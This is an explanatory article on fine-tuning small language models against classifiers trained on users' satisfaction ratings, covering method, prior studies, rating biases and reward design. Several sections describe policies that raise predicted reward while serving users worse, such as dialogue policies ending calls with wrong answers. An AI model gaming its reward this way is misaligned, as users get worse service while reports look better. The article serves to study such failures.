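# Fine-tuning a small language model with a classifier trained on user satisfaction ratings: the method and how it fails

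## The training loop and its parts

Fine-tuning with a satisfaction classifier adjusts a language model to earn higher ratings from its users. Users of a chatbot rate its replies, or whole conversations, from 1 to 5. A second model, the satisfaction classifier, learns from these ratings to predict the rating a given text would get. Developers then stop training the classifier and train the chatbot's model to produce text with higher predicted ratings. The method closely resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), except that RLHF usually relies on hired annotators who compare outputs with each other, while this method relies on users who rate one output at a time.

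### Language model, policy and reward

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any beginning of a text it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole output is the product of these steps:

p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the output. If the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, and a full stop after "Sorry" a probability of 0.5, then one reply in ten will begin with those two tokens. The program writes a reply by drawing tokens one by one according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different reply each time. Training depends on this randomness because it involves selecting among several different replies.

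The probabilities depend on the model's weights (also called parameters), the millions or billions of numbers inside it. Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict the next token across a large body of text. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training that changes them for a particular purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that people have written. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, explains that supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model token by token towards one particular text, while RLHF uses a score for the whole response and can also push the model away from bad responses.

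In reinforcement learning, the policy is the language model seen as a rule for choosing an action (the output) in a given situation (the prompt). The reward is the single number that training tries to raise. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that many methods treat each prompt as a separate problem, so each reply receives one reward and nothing carries over to the next prompt. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. Training penalizes the policy for diverging from this copy. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) warned in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that without such a penalty, a policy trained only to raise a classifier's score ends up writing incoherent text.

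A classifier is a model that sorts its inputs into classes. The satisfaction classifier has five classes, one for each rating, and assigns a probability to each. Developers commonly build one from another pretrained language model by replacing the layer that predicts tokens with a small layer that predicts ratings.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose a shop runs a support chatbot and has already trained a satisfaction classifier on its customers' ratings. The loop then runs like this:

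1. The training program draws a prompt from a stock of customer messages, say "My parcel is a week late."
2. The policy writes several replies to it, often four or five.
3. The classifier scores each reply. One asks for the order number and offers to trace the parcel, and scores 4.2. Another recites the delivery policy and scores 2.9.
4. The program changes the policy's weights slightly, so that the first reply becomes a little more probable and the second a little less. Methods that work this way are called policy gradient methods.

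Then the program draws the next prompt. Ziegler and colleagues repeated the cycle for two million outputs per run.

Only the policy's weights change during training. The classifier and the reference model are frozen, and no users rate the new replies. Instead, the classifier predicts how satisfied users would be, based on what it learned from the old chatbot's replies. Ziegler and colleagues warned that the further the policy moves from its starting point, the less its outputs resemble the text on which the scoring model was trained.

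"Small" here means a policy of roughly 100 million to a few billion parameters. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained policies of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on four graphics cards. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 256 data-centre processors for a day or two to train a 70-billion-parameter model on heart reactions from users of Meta's chatbot.

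### Why developers use single ratings

The main attraction of user ratings is their low cost. A service with users can collect them as a by-product, while example answers cost far more because someone competent has to write each one. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with fictional characters, asks for a star rating on 5% of replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with the standard procedure, in which contractors rank tens of thousands of responses by hand. On eBay, shoppers left 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale for 69,412 machine-translated product titles, and Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tried to train a translation model on them in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*

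The classifier can also be small, which matters when it has to score every output of a long training run. Chai used classifiers to pick the best of several candidate replies. A classifier with 124 million parameters lengthened the average conversation by 28%, and one with 1.5 billion by 33%. Using ten times more training data helped more than twice as much as making the classifier ten times larger. These classifiers predicted whether users would keep chatting without asking for a new reply, so the figures are only indirect evidence about classifiers trained on satisfaction ratings.

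The more common design is a reward model trained on pairs. Annotators see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one, and the model learns to score outputs so that the preferred one tends to score higher. As Liu and colleagues explain, adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. A classifier of single outputs instead predicts a rating on the users' own scale, so a predicted 3 can be checked against the rating a user gives.

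A single rating mixes the quality of the reply with the difficulty of the request and the generosity of the rater. Comparing pairs reduces this problem because the same person judges both replies to the same prompt. Ziegler and colleagues chose comparisons partly because people in early trials struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. But a live service normally shows one reply, and few users would stay to grade an alternative.

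*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) compared the two designs directly. In the experiment, 16 students rated 800 German-to-English translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others judged the same translations in pairs. Agreement between raters was similarly poor in both groups, at 0.23 and 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Correcting for each student's habit of rating high or low raised agreement on the single ratings to 0.28. The researchers then trained a reward estimator on each kind of feedback and used each estimator to fine-tune a translation model. Single ratings improved BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a human translation, by 1.1 points, and pairs improved it by 0.8.

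That is a respectable result for single ratings, but the conditions were favorable. The students were fluent in both languages, and each rated enough translations to reveal their own rating habits. Each translation's score was also an average over many raters. A developer has none of these advantages when a customer rates one reply and leaves.

### The closest published studies

Searches of preprints found no study that combines real users' 1-to-5 ratings, a frozen classifier and a small text-generating model. The searches covered 2025 and 2026 less thoroughly than earlier years, and companies may well use this method without publishing.

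Several recent papers sound similar to this method but differ from it. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) and *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) use reinforcement learning to train the model that predicts satisfaction, but don't use its predictions to train a chatbot. *RLHS* (2025) uses satisfaction ratings from 1 to 5, but they come from AI-simulated customers. *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) does fine-tune a language model against a learned reward, but derives that reward from Reddit conversations.

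Older work on dialogue systems includes three more related methods. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, asked crowdworkers whether each of a chatbot's replies was satisfactory. Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, used a true five-class classifier as the reward for a telephone-style information system. MILABOT, the Alexa chatbot described in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017), learned from users' scores, which ran from 1 to 5 according to *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (2018).

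| Who rated | Scale | Classifier or other scorer | What training changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues: eBay shoppers | 1 to 5 stars | Regression network, not frozen | Small translation model, using logged outputs |
| Kreutzer and colleagues: 16 students | 1 to 5 | Regression network | Small translation model, by policy gradient |
| Li and colleagues: raters in existing datasets | 1 to 5 | 150M-parameter regression model that also needs a reference answer | Language models of 1.5B and 3B, by policy gradient |
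| Ziegler and colleagues, sentiment test: Amazon reviewers, rating products | Positive or negative | Small frozen classifier | 124M language model, by policy gradient |
| Irvine and colleagues: app users | 1 to 4 stars, plus behaviour | GPT-2 classifiers, from 124M | Nothing; the classifier picks among replies of a 6B model |
| Han and colleagues: users of Meta's chatbot | Heart reaction or none | 8B classifier | 70B language model, using the best of four replies |
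| Xu and colleagues: crowdworkers | Satisfactory or not | 311M classifier | Chatbots of about 3B, using top-ranked replies |
| Ultes: three experts | 1 to 5 | Five-class recurrent network | A policy that picks dialogue moves, with simulated users |
| *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*: Alexa users | 1 to 5 | Regression model | A scorer that picks among candidate replies |

(M stands for million parameters and B for billion.)

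The eBay study comes closest to this method in its ratings, and the sentiment test by Ziegler and colleagues comes closest in its training setup. But the classifier in the sentiment test learned from Amazon reviewers' ratings of products and then scored continuations of novels. There is evidence for each part of the method, though how the parts behave together in one system has to be inferred.

### Classifier error and rating error

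A policy can earn a high reward and still serve users badly for two reasons. The first is classifier error, in which the classifier mispredicts users' ratings. For example, it might predict 4.6 for a reply that users would rate 3. The second is rating error, in which the prediction is correct, but users give a high rating to a reply that serves them badly. They might rate a reply 4.6 because it promises that a parcel will arrive tomorrow, when the parcel will not arrive.

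Classifier error and rating error need different fixes. More ratings or a better classifier can reduce classifier error. They don't help with rating error and can make its effects worse, because a more accurate classifier steers the policy more accurately towards replies that people like but shouldn't.

At eBay, the estimator's predictions correlated only weakly (0.12) with the ratings that shoppers gave to titles outside its training data. When Kreutzer and colleagues trained the translation model with the estimator's help, the estimated user reward rose from 53.9 to 55.4, but BLEU did not change and the output needed more editing to become a correct translation. The team attributes this to the estimator giving much too high a score to translations with serious faults.

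The ratings themselves were also doubtful. Three bilingual experts graded 1,000 of the same titles, and their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). Some of this must be noise in the experts' ratings, because they hardly agreed with one another. But shoppers saw the translated title beside a photograph of the product, and may have been rating the product or the purchase instead of the translation. If so, even a perfect estimator of their ratings would have pushed the translation model towards something other than good translation.

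The eBay study could not determine how much of the damage came from each of the two errors. It used BLEU, which compares an output with a reference text, and nobody showed the new translations to shoppers. Separating the errors would have required showing the optimised outputs to new users, asking them the same question as before, and checking whether they rated the outputs as highly as the classifier predicted.

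Suppose the old chatbot averaged 3.9 and the classifier predicts 4.6 for the new one. If new users rate the new one 4.0 on average, most of the predicted gain was classifier error. Audiences change, so the comparison needs a control group that talks to the old chatbot over the same days. Irvine and colleagues reported only differences from such a group for this reason. Testing the classifier on a fresh sample of the old chatbot's replies is not a substitute, because it may predict those ratings well and still fail on the unfamiliar text that optimisation produces. Han and colleagues ran a live test of this kind at Meta, and the models with higher predicted scores received more hearts, up to 28% more than the baseline.

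A pass rules out a fault in the classifier but not rating error. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose judgements trained it, because success shows only that the model has fitted those judgements. Detecting rating error requires a measure that doesn't depend on users' opinions of the reply. For the parcel chatbot, that could be the share of late parcels that customers eventually received.

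## What a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5 records

What a satisfaction classifier can learn depends on what the service asked its users to rate, when it asked, and who answered. Some services ask about a single reply. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, a study from November 2026, users of a search engine rated its AI Overview, a generated summary above the ordinary results, through a pop-up below the summary. Other services ask about a whole conversation. In *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019), ten people carried out tasks with Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and rated each session at its end.

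Annotators can also rate recorded conversations on the users' behalf. This is easier to organise, but annotators don't react as users do. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) examined 33 conversations in which the user's rating and the annotator's were at least two points apart. The main cause was that one of them was less patient with the length of the replies.

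A rating of 3 is especially ambiguous. On the Alexa scale, it meant "moderately satisfied (or slightly dissatisfied)", and the Amazon team counted it as satisfactory. The search engine's pop-up asked everyone who chose 3 why they were dissatisfied. Pooling the two sets of ratings would therefore mix 3s treated as satisfied with 3s treated as dissatisfied.

### What goes into the number

Suppose two customers get the same reply, "Your parcel will arrive on Thursday." One needed the parcel today for a birthday and gives the reply a 2, while the other had feared it was lost and gives a 5. If both had sent the same message beforehand, the classifier can't distinguish them, and its best prediction for either is 3.5. Mood and the difficulty of the request affect ratings in the same way.

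Some ratings reflect a wish that the user never stated. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives the example of a user who asked for a pasta recipe and later complained that it should have been vegan. The complaint is useful for serving that user, but if it were used to train a model for everyone, it would lower the score of a good recipe. The researchers therefore had a language model filter out feedback that should not apply to all users who ask the same question.

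Accuracy may affect ratings less than one would hope. In the search engine's data, users' ratings correlated at 0.23 to 0.32 with automatic measures of whether an overview answered the question, but at only 0.03 to 0.08 with measures of whether it stuck to its sources. These automatic measures are rough, which would weaken any correlation. But *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) similarly reports that users' ratings of correctness did not change significantly when researchers varied the factual correctness of answers.

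### Unequal steps and personal scales

The five ratings have an order, but the steps between them need not be equal. For a separate task, Bodigutla and colleagues gave annotators a scale on which 2 meant that Alexa understood the request but did nothing to satisfy it, and 3 meant that it partly satisfied the request or explained how to get it done. A 4 meant that it satisfied the request but with unneeded information or extra turns, and a 5 meant that it satisfied the request completely and efficiently. An average counts the step from 2 to 3 and the step from 4 to 5 as one point each, though the first is the difference between no help and some help and the second saves the user a little time.

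People also use the scale differently. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) cites earlier research suggesting that some raters avoid the extremes while others use them freely. The usual correction is to standardise ratings within each user:

z = (r − m) / s

The corrected rating is (r − m)/s, where r is the rating, m is the user's average rating and s is the standard deviation of that user's ratings. Suppose Ana has given 5, 5, 4 and 4, so m = 4.5 and s = 0.5. Ben has given 3, 3, 1 and 1, so m = 2 and s = 1. Ana's 4 becomes −1 and Ben's 3 becomes +1. If their ratings differ only because Ana is generous and Ben is strict, the corrected numbers are fairer than the originals.

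But Ben may have had worse service, perhaps because he asks about lost parcels, which the chatbot handles badly, while Ana asks about opening hours. Standardising gives both users an average of zero, which removes the real difference in service and makes Ben's least bad replies look as good as Ana's best. The formula also fails for a user who always gives 5, because s is then zero.

The search engine's 6,589 ratings came from about 5,400 people, or 1.2 each, which is too few for this correction. A common compromise is to subtract only a fraction, n / (n + k), of the difference between the user's average and the overall average, where n is the number of ratings the user has given. The constant k is larger when individual ratings are noisy compared with the lasting differences between users. With k = 4 and an overall average of 3.9, a user whose only rating is a 5 is 1.1 above average, and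 the correction subtracts a fifth of that, so the 5 becomes 4.78. For a user with 36 ratings that average 5, it subtracts nine tenths of the difference, so a 5 becomes 4.01.

### Users who do not rate

Few users give ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined a coding assistant and found that developers clicked thumbs up or down on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. *UXBench* (2026) also found explicit feedback extremely sparse in a sample of 400,000 turns, and notes that users get little immediate benefit from giving it.

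Sparse ratings do harm mainly because the people who rate are not typical. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 users are content and 400 are unhappy, and that 10% of the content users leave a rating but only 2% of the unhappy ones do. The service collects 60 favourable ratings and 8 unfavourable ones, so it records 88% satisfaction although only 60% of users are content.

The size of the distortion depends only on the ratio between the two response rates:

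observed odds = true odds × (response rate of content users / response rate of unhappy users)

In this example, 600 users are content and 400 are not, so the true odds that a user is content are 1.5, or 60%. Content users respond five times as often as the others, so the odds among users who respond are 7.5, and the service records 88% as content. If the two response rates were swapped, the odds would be 0.3 and the service would record 23%.

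The direction of the bias varies between services. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) assumes that dissatisfied users respond more often, the reverse of the example above. The share of favourable ratings doesn't show which group responds more often. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of sampled thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude were positive in October 2024, and warns that the raters are self-selected. The true share would be 61% if satisfied users were twice as likely as dissatisfied users to give a rating, and 86% if they were half as likely.

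*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* describes a correction that groups conversations by topic and weights each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of the feedback. Suppose deliveries and refunds each make up half of a chatbot's conversations. Deliveries receive 60 ratings, 54 of them positive, and refunds receive 10, 4 of them positive. Weighting lowers the positive share from 83% to 65%. The correction works only if the decision to rate is unrelated to satisfaction within each topic. If unhappy refund customers leave without rating, 65% is still too high. A more complex model in the same paper relaxes this assumption by estimating a separate sentiment parameter for each topic.

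For training, the worst case is a reply that drives unhappy users away, because those users leave no rating. Suppose 1,000 customers with late parcels receive an offer to trace the parcel, which satisfies 700 of them, while the other 300 stay to complain. Another 1,000 receive a long restatement of the delivery policy, which satisfies 400, while the other 600 close the window. One in ten of those who stay leaves a rating, with satisfied customers giving 5 and unhappy ones 1. The offer to trace gets 70 fives and 30 ones, an average of 3.8. The policy restatement gets 40 fives, an average of 5. A classifier trained on these ratings will score the policy restatement higher, and reinforcement learning will make such replies more common.

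Collecting more ratings in the same way would only produce more fives for the recital. A test on held-out ratings would not reveal the problem either, because the same people are missing from the test. Surveys at the end of a conversation are especially likely to miss people, since a user who gives up halfway may never see the question. Users who do reach it can often skip it, as users of the Alexa chatbot MILABOT could.

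Users' behaviour can supply some of the missing feedback. One rule in *UXBench* counts a user's next message as negative feedback if it comes too soon for them to have read the reply properly. *Reading Between the Lines* measures the sentiment of the user's next message. Both methods need a next message, and the 600 customers who closed the window never sent one. Counting every departure as a failure would be wrong, because people also leave when they have what they came for.

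### Dividing one rating among several replies

When users rate a whole conversation, the developer still needs a score for each reply. A customer might give a 2 to a conversation in which the first three replies were helpful but the model misread the order number in the fourth and last.

The simplest fix is to copy the conversation's rating to each reply, so all four replies count as 2s, even though three of them deserved better. Over many conversations these errors partly cancel out, because good replies turn up more often in well-rated conversations. But the classifier needs far more data to learn which replies are good. Copying also turns one person's opinion of a 20-reply conversation into 20 training examples.

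Dividing a conversation's rating equally among its replies gives shares that add up to the user's rating, which suits training methods that sum rewards over a conversation. But a rating of 4 gives each reply 2 points in a conversation with two replies and 0.5 in one with eight. A classifier trained on these shares would learn to give lower scores to replies from long conversations.

Early attempts to recover ratings of single turns from an overall rating did poorly. *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2013) describes two from 2010. One was hardly above chance on a five-point scale. The other matched 19% of ratings on a seven-point scale, where guessing would match 14%. Modern language models might do better, since they can use the text of the conversation to identify where it went wrong.

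Predicting satisfaction with a whole conversation from ratings of its turns is easier. Bodigutla and colleagues predicted whether users were satisfied with a whole Alexa session, and accuracy rose from 68% to 79% when they added predicted ratings of the individual turns. The test set held only about 100 sessions, so the gain was roughly 11 more correct predictions.

The remaining option is to have someone rate every turn. Ultes and colleagues point out that phone callers won't put up with this, because it interrupts and lengthens the call, and most of them just want their information.

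### Interaction quality: experts rate each turn

Researchers on telephone dialogue systems therefore had experts rate the calls. The measure, called interaction quality, is a rating from 1 to 5 of how well a call has gone up to a given turn. *A Parameterized and Annotated Spoken Dialog Corpus* (Schmitt, Ultes and Minker, 2012) presented the standard dataset, which comes from Let's Go, a bus information line in Pittsburgh. Three experts rated each of 4,885 turns in 200 calls, and the middle of their three ratings became the label.

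Human raters reached an average recall of 0.69 on this task, meaning the share of turns they labelled correctly, averaged over the five ratings. Guessing would give 0.2. Agreement was much worse on Alexa sessions, where people jump between topics. Bodigutla and colleagues found that ratings of interaction quality had an average correlation of only 0.20 between annotators, and 0.32 between annotators and users. When annotators judged each response by itself, which doesn't require keeping track of everything that came before, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.76. The study had only eight users, and Amazon was testing its own scheme against a rival one, but the gap is large.

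Ultes and colleagues compared users' ratings with experts' ratings of 128 calls to the bus line. The users, 38 people in a laboratory, rated the calls as they went along, and the experts, advanced students of computer science and engineering, rated the recordings. The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 and a chance-corrected agreement of 0.5. Some of this agreement was guaranteed, because the rating for every call started at 5.

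The researchers' classifiers predicted user ratings with an average recall of 0.36 to 0.50, depending on the algorithm, when trained on user ratings, and 0.34 or 0.35 when trained on expert ratings. This difference is a reason for caution about the researchers' conclusion that expert ratings are a good enough substitute for most purposes.

### What happened when estimated quality became the reward

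Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, trained a five-class classifier on the bus calls and used its estimate as a reward. The policy was a small program that chose the system's next move, such as asking a question or confirming an answer, and wrote no text of its own. The reward for a call of T turns with a final estimated quality of q was

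R = 5 × (q − 1) − T

A six-turn call with an estimated quality of 4 earns 15 − 6 = 9 points. For comparison, the team trained other policies on task success, with 20 points if the caller got the right information and 0 if not, minus one point per turn. The callers were simulated, and the simulator garbled a set share of what they said. Each policy trained on 1,000 calls. The results below are for a hotel search in Cambridge and are averaged over three runs with 100 test calls each.

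| Garbled input | Success rate, trained on success | Success rate, trained on estimated quality | Estimated quality, trained on success | Estimated quality, trained on estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 3.02 | 3.32 |
| 15% | 0.79 | 0.66 | 2.69 | 3.21 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.55 | 2.13 | 2.72 |

At 15% garbled input, the policy trained on estimated quality scored half a point higher on quality but found the right hotel much less often, the largest drop in success in the experiment. In most other searches the two kinds of policy succeeded about equally often. For San Francisco restaurants at 15%, the quality-trained policy succeeded somewhat more often (0.65 against 0.58), though the difference was not statistically significant.

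This could happen because the classifier's 16 inputs covered things like repeated questions and the speech recogniser's confidence, but not whether the caller had found a hotel. A policy could therefore raise its reward with short, smooth calls that ended in the wrong answer. The higher quality scores are weak evidence of better service, because they came from the same classifier that supplied the reward.

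Ultes repeated the experiment with a better classifier, a recurrent network that reads the turns in sequence, and the gap in success narrowed. With 15% of the input garbled, average success over five kinds of search was 0.92 for policies trained on success, 0.89 for those trained with the old classifier and 0.91 for those trained with the new one. Estimated quality was 3.02 with the success reward and 3.20 with the new classifier. As before, the classifier used for the reward also estimated the quality.

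A classifier trained on single turns can get an inflated test score if turns from the same call appear in both the training and the test data. In the same paper, the new network's average recall was 0.75 when calls could be split this way, but 0.54 when Ultes kept all the turns from a call in the same set.

Ultes and colleagues also trained policies for a restaurant search with paid human callers. They compared task success, estimated quality, and the callers' own satisfaction on a six-point scale as rewards. All three led to similar success rates, but the callers' own ratings produced slightly higher satisfaction than the other two. This is the only one of these experiments in which people judged the result. The finding is fairly encouraging, although the team trained just two policies per reward on a simple task.

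These classifiers did not use the words of the conversation as input. Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, trained one on text, as a chatbot developer would. On a difficult version of the bus task with simulated callers, its reward produced 97% success, compared with 81% for the success reward. On a restaurant search task, the same classifier's reward produced 44% success, compared with 99% for the success reward. The restaurant test was preliminary and its results varied widely between runs, but the classifier may have partly learned features specific to conversations about buses rather than general signs of satisfaction.

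### Inferring satisfaction from behaviour

*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* shows that ratings are hard to predict even with more information than the text. Besides the search engine's logs, the researchers collected 554 rated queries from 31 people in a laboratory. Their language model, which had 8 billion parameters, received the query, the overview and a record of how long the overview was on screen, which results the user opened and what they searched for next. It interpreted each action in turn and then predicted the rating.

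On 1,318 test queries from the logs, the predictions correlated with users' ratings at 0.46 and were off by 1.08 points on average. This was the best of more than 20 methods, but the error is still large for a scale that runs from 1 to 5.

User behaviour is hard to interpret. One user who searched for "Conference poster layout" kept the overview on screen for 42.6 seconds. A version of the model with simpler training treated this as a sign that the overview was comprehensive, but the user had ticked "Too Verbose".

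The researchers also tested a larger model, which had not been trained on the ratings, with the behaviour records removed. The correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.35 on the search logs and from 0.41 to 0.29 in the laboratory data, and the average error on the logs grew from 1.16 to 1.44 points. A classifier that supplies rewards during fine-tuning has to work without behaviour records, because no user has yet seen the replies it scores. Training on ratings might recover some of the lost accuracy. The researchers suggest using predicted satisfaction as a reward in future work, but their best model could score a new overview only after someone had read it.

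## From predicted rating to a single reward number

Reinforcement learning needs one reward number for each reply. To get one from a satisfaction classifier, developers have to decide how the classifier predicts a rating and how to turn that prediction into a reward. Both decisions affect which replies the policy learns to write.

### Predicting a rating from text

The classifier takes the prompt and the output as one text. A pretrained language model, the encoder, converts this text into a list of numbers, φ(x, y), which developers often read off at the last token. The list has 768 numbers for the small version of GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, according to Liu and colleagues. A small final layer then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

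z = w · φ(x, y) + b

Training adjusts w and b, and usually the encoder's weights as well, to lower a number called the loss. The three common designs differ in how many scores the final layer computes and how they calculate the loss.

A five-class design computes five scores, one per rating, and converts them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₅))

If the user gave rating s, the cross-entropy loss is −log pₛ, which is small when the classifier assigned that rating a high probability. This design can represent any pattern of ratings, including the split ratings of a reply that people either love or hate. But the loss doesn't account for the order of the ratings, so mistaking a 5 for a 1 isn't penalized more than mistaking it for a 4.

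A regression design computes a single score z and compares it with t = (s − 1)/4, which rescales the user's rating s from 1–5 to 0–1. The loss is the squared error, (z − t)². Li and colleagues used this design for PrefBERT, their 150-million-parameter scorer. The average rating minimises the squared error, so regression accounts for the order of the ratings, but it treats the steps between adjacent ratings as equal. It also gives the same score to a reply that everyone rates 3 and a reply that half the users rate 1 and the other half rate 5.

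An ordinal design answers four yes-or-no questions: is the rating at least 2, at least 3, at least 4, and equal to 5? If qₖ is the predicted probability that the rating is at least k, the loss is

−Σ [log qₖ if s ≥ k, otherwise log(1 − qₖ)], summed over k = 2, 3, 4, 5

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used this loss to train reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its labels came from a language model rather than from user ratings. The language model classified users' follow-up messages in 186,000 chatbot exchanges into four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction.

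Suppose a user rates a reply 5, and the classifier gave that rating a probability of 0.4. The loss then depends on where the classifier put the other 0.6:

| Prediction | Cross-entropy | Squared error of the average, rescaled | Ordinal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on a rating of 4 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 on a rating of 1 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 3.67 |

The four answers of an ordinal model can contradict each other, for instance by giving a 70% chance of at least 4 but only a 60% chance of at least 3. One remedy is to compute a single score f and compare it with four fixed thresholds, b₂ < b₃ < b₄ < b₅:

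qₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(bₖ − f))

A higher f raises all four probabilities together and keeps them in order. This makes the model less flexible, because thresholds that fit replies with mostly middling ratings can't also fit a reply that gets only 1s and 5s. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) applies ordinal regression to pairs of outputs, where annotators mark how much better one output is than the other.

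### From five probabilities to one reward

Suppose the classifier makes these predictions for two outputs:

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.20, 0, 0, 0, 0.80 |
| Expected rating | 4.0 | **4.2** |
| Chance of at least 4 | 0.75 | **0.80** |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | **2.9** | 2.6 |
| Expected value if ratings count as 1, 2, 4, 4.5, 5 | **4.3** | 4.2 |

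The expected rating is the sum of each rating multiplied by its probability. It is the obvious choice, and it favours B even though one user in five would give B the lowest rating. Peng and colleagues' ordinal model calculates the same quantity as 1 plus the sum of the "at least k" probabilities, which for A is 1 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.75 + 0.40 = 4.0. The team chose ordinal regression partly because it doesn't assume equal steps between levels, but this conversion reintroduces that assumption.

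The predicted chance of a rating of at least 4 suits a service that only needs to know whether users are satisfied. This reward doesn't increase when a reply improves from a 1 to a 3 or from a 4 to a 5. A classifier trained on only two outcomes, satisfied or not, outputs probabilities that rank replies, and in Han and colleagues' live test the models with higher predicted scores received more heart reactions. Peng and colleagues' argument that such a classifier can't rank replies, and so can't serve as a reward model, therefore seems too strong.

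Subtracting a standard deviation penalises replies that divide users. It favours A over B, but a reply that everyone rates 3 would score 3.0 and beat both, even though three quarters of users would give A a 4 or 5. The subtraction can therefore train the policy to write bland replies. The penalty is also the same whether the spread comes from users disagreeing about the reply or from the classifier lacking the information to predict what they think.

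In the last row of the table, the step from 2 to 3 is worth twice its usual value, and the two steps above it are worth half of theirs. That might suit the Alexa annotation scale, on which 2 meant no help and 3 meant some help. These values put A ahead, although the predictions haven't changed.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, explain why such values matter. Training maximises average reward, so a gain of 5 on one prompt counts as much as gains of 1 on five prompts. Differences between ratings from 1 to 5 aren't comparable in this way, because users choose the ratings as labels, not amounts. If the reward is the expected rating, a policy's average reward rises when five replies improve from 4 to 5 and a sixth drops from 5 to 1. Customers might not accept that exchange, especially if the sixth reply concerned a refund.

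Changing the scale of the reward affects training even though the ranking of replies stays the same. Differences between rewards are four times as large on a 1-to-5 scale as on a 0-to-1 scale, so the penalty for diverging from the reference model counts for only a quarter as much on the 1-to-5 scale unless the developer adjusts it.

### Rare ratings and calibration

Satisfaction ratings are often lopsided. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's ratings are 5s, 15% are 4s, 5% are 3s, 4% are 2s and 6% are 1s. A classifier that always predicts 5 is right 70% of the time, but it is useless as a reward because every reply gets the same score. Its recall averaged over the five ratings is 0.2, no better than guessing, so this measure reveals the problem.

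A common remedy is to give rare ratings more weight in the loss. If the weights are inversely proportional to frequency, each 1 counts almost twelve times as much as each 5. The classifier then gets better at detecting bad replies, but it assigns probabilities as if all five ratings were equally common. Suppose the probabilities for A and B above came from an ideal classifier trained without weights. Training with these weights would change the expected ratings to 3.1 for A and 2.0 for B, so A would then beat B even though neither the users nor the reward formula had changed. The developer can undo this distortion by multiplying each probability by the frequency of its rating and rescaling the five results to add up to 1.

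A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often users give each rating. For example, if it gives each of a set of replies an 80% chance of a 5, about 80% of them should get a 5. Developers often measure calibration by grouping predictions of similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. If the classifier is overconfident, dividing the scores z₁ to z₅ by a constant greater than 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The developer chooses the constant that gives the lowest loss on held-out ratings.

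Peng and colleagues report a calibration error of 2.8% for their reward model and 8.8% for ArmoRM, an earlier one. These errors measure how closely each model's confidence in picking the better of two replies matched its accuracy, after the team had fitted a correction on half of the test data. They don't show that a predicted 4.2 corresponds to an average rating of 4.2. In the same test, accuracy rose to 87% when the team discarded the half of the comparisons with the smallest score differences, so small differences in reward are less reliable.

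A classifier can also be well calibrated without distinguishing one reply from another. If a chatbot's average rating is 3.9, a classifier that predicts 3.9 for every reply is right on average.

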